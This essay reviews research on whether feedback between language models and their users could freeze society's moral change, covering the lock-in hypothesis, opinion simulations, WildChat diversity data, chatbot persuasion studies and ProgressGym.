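Society could keep changing even if every model lagged behind it, because people also learn from one another, from experience and from new arguments. Models could stop that change only if they learned from people who had already learned from models. Weidinger and colleagues described such a loop in 2021. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) described it mathematically, then looked for it in simulations and in records of chatbot use.

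In the mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, each of them makes a slightly inaccurate measurement of it. The users do not talk to each other, but each reveals an overall belief to the language model, which pools these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users double count their own beliefs because they treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains what they believed a moment earlier.

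Let λ₁ be how much the language model trusts each user and λ₂ how much each user trusts the language model. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's beliefs fail to converge on the truth, with probability 1, if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is how much confidence comes back from a round trip for each unit sent. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.1, one unit of the language model's confidence gives each user 0.1 units, and each user returns 0.01 units, for a total of 1. If both trust values rise to 0.11, each round trip returns 1.21 units, so one unit grows to 6.7 after ten trips. New measurements add only a fixed amount of confidence at each step, so they soon have almost no effect. The group becomes increasingly certain of a number determined largely by early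 errors.

If the language model trusts each additional person as much as the last, the threshold looks easy to cross, because each extra user raises the left side. But Qiu and colleagues concede that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the language model gives the whole public a fixed total weight, no greater than the weight it gives its own view. The number of users then drops out of the formula, and lock-in requires users to trust the model more than they trust themselves.

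The mathematics also fits values less well than facts. The proof assumes that there is one right number and that everyone's measurements point towards it. People's moral experiences differ and may not point to a common answer, so the proof does not show what a society arguing about marriage would converge on. Even if the theory is right, it supports the worry that moral change will stop, but not the worry that society will return to older values or get stuck at outdated norms, because the point where beliefs settle depends on chance in the early rounds rather than on the age of the training text.

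Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 simulated people with written opinions on a topic from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model also played an authority that read all 100 opinions and gave everyone a summary. Each simulated person then revised their opinion according to an assigned level of trust in the authority. The researchers placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring. Opinions started at both ends of the scale, with an average near 0.5, and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds of this process.

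An authority that averaged everyone's opinions would have drawn the group towards the middle, so something in the loop amplified one side. That could have been the feedback or GPT-4.1-Nano's own leanings, since the same model wrote every opinion. The simulated people were also told to consult the authority and update their views, and they had little reason to resist. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations are much simpler than real life, and would like future versions to give people new evidence as well as the authority's view.

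For evidence from real users, they extracted about 5.4 million concepts from WildChat conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts near the top and specific ones below. They measured diversity by how far apart the concepts in users' messages lay, from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

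The researchers gave more weight to what happened when the site switched to a new version of a model, because a gradual change in users' interests should not suddenly speed up on that date. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches for which there were data. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for language, time and other factors. All six measures of diversity fell after version updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

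The evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that people's values converged. The measure counts what people write about, not which side they take. A user who asks for arguments for abortion and one who asks for arguments against it raise the same concept, so the diversity of concepts could fall while disagreement grew. The sharp bends are also hard to attribute to users' beliefs, because a new version may encourage different uses as soon as it is released. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred and that other events could have contributed.

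They also describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias, which other researchers dispute. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate the collection and that its users are anonymous. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and warns that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. It also finds that people's habits with chatbots persist, and cites work showing that users' opening messages become more alike over time. Habit could therefore explain some of a long decline in diversity, but not a change in the trend on a particular day.

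A better test would assign people at random to different chatbots. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside AI companies could run such an experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

### Influence and resistance

The loop also depends on people adopting what chatbots tell them. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), participants learned about debated topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and 66.3% of those with the chatbot kept the same attitude. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants talked to chatbots prompted to take a political position and try to persuade them. The chatbots did shift attitudes, and people with moderate views seemed the most open to persuasion. Some people with more extreme views became more attached to their reasons when the chatbot disagreed. If this pattern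 holds outside the laboratory, a society that relied on chatbots could become more divided instead of converging.

Changing what people say is also easier than changing what they do. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers invited people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit to talk to a chatbot. A sizeable minority reflected on their behaviour and some expressed willingness to change it, but the researchers found no difference in later behaviour between those who talked to it and a control group.

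These encounters are brief, so they cannot rule out a slow effect from years of daily use. The persuasive power of models is also not constant. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were somewhat less persuasive than people in early studies, but that adding the studies of 2024 and 2025 brought the difference close to zero, perhaps because newer studies used longer and more personal conversations. A model can affect a whole society without being more persuasive than a person, because one widely used model can push millions of people the same way, while individual persuaders disagree with one another and their effects partly cancel.

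The similarity of the models' answers therefore matters as much as their persuasiveness. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for its own verdict on whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion and abortion can ever be justified. They asked in the languages that the World Values Survey and a similar European survey had used for the same questions in each country. The model's verdicts differed less between Western and non-Western countries than citizens' answers did. Its answers condemned cheating and bribery almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do, but its answers on political violence varied more between countries than the public's did.

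Vicario and colleagues measured one model's output and did not study its users. If people in many countries adopted such answers, some differences between countries would shrink, but values could still change over time. Models from different companies also differ, and Kirgis found that those from the same company tend to cluster. A society that used models from several companies would receive less uniform advice.

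Personalised chatbots could instead freeze existing divisions between people. Under the superposition view, a user's wording helps select the outlook of the reply, so each user may hear something close to the view they already hold. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. A measure of diversity across the whole population would not detect this kind of freezing.

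### Training for moral change

*ProgressGym* (2024) describes an attempt to prevent lock-in by teaching models how values change. It supplies nine centuries of historical text and 18 models that represent different periods. Its three tasks test whether an alignment method (a way of training a model to follow human values) can keep up with changing values, predict changes before they happen, or manage the feedback between human and AI values. As a starting point, it proposes lifelong methods, which keep realigning a model as values change, and extrapolative methods, which project past changes into the future.

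A lifelong method would shorten a model's lag, but it would also copy the public's mistakes. An extrapolative method assumes that trends will continue. American acceptance of same-sex relations rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, and a straight line through those two figures gives 77% for 2026, which is 15 points above the actual figure. Predicting a change also doesn't establish that it is progress. Historical text alone cannot settle that question, because writers of each period tended to defend the norms of their own time.

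MacAskill's advice is more cautious. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in is unavoidable, open-minded and morally exploratory values are better than narrow ones, but that removing the risk of lock-in would be better still. Applied to language models, this would count against both projecting today's trend forward and preserving past norms.

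Older values are not always worse. FASPE, an organisation concerned with professional ethics, describes how quickly a modern and educated society abandoned its moral values under Nazism. Professionals used the idea of the nation's "health" to justify the forced sterilisation and killing of disabled people. A language model retrained every year on German newspapers of the time would have followed this change. A model last trained in 1932 would have kept the eugenic ideas that were already popular, but also the older objections to killing patients.
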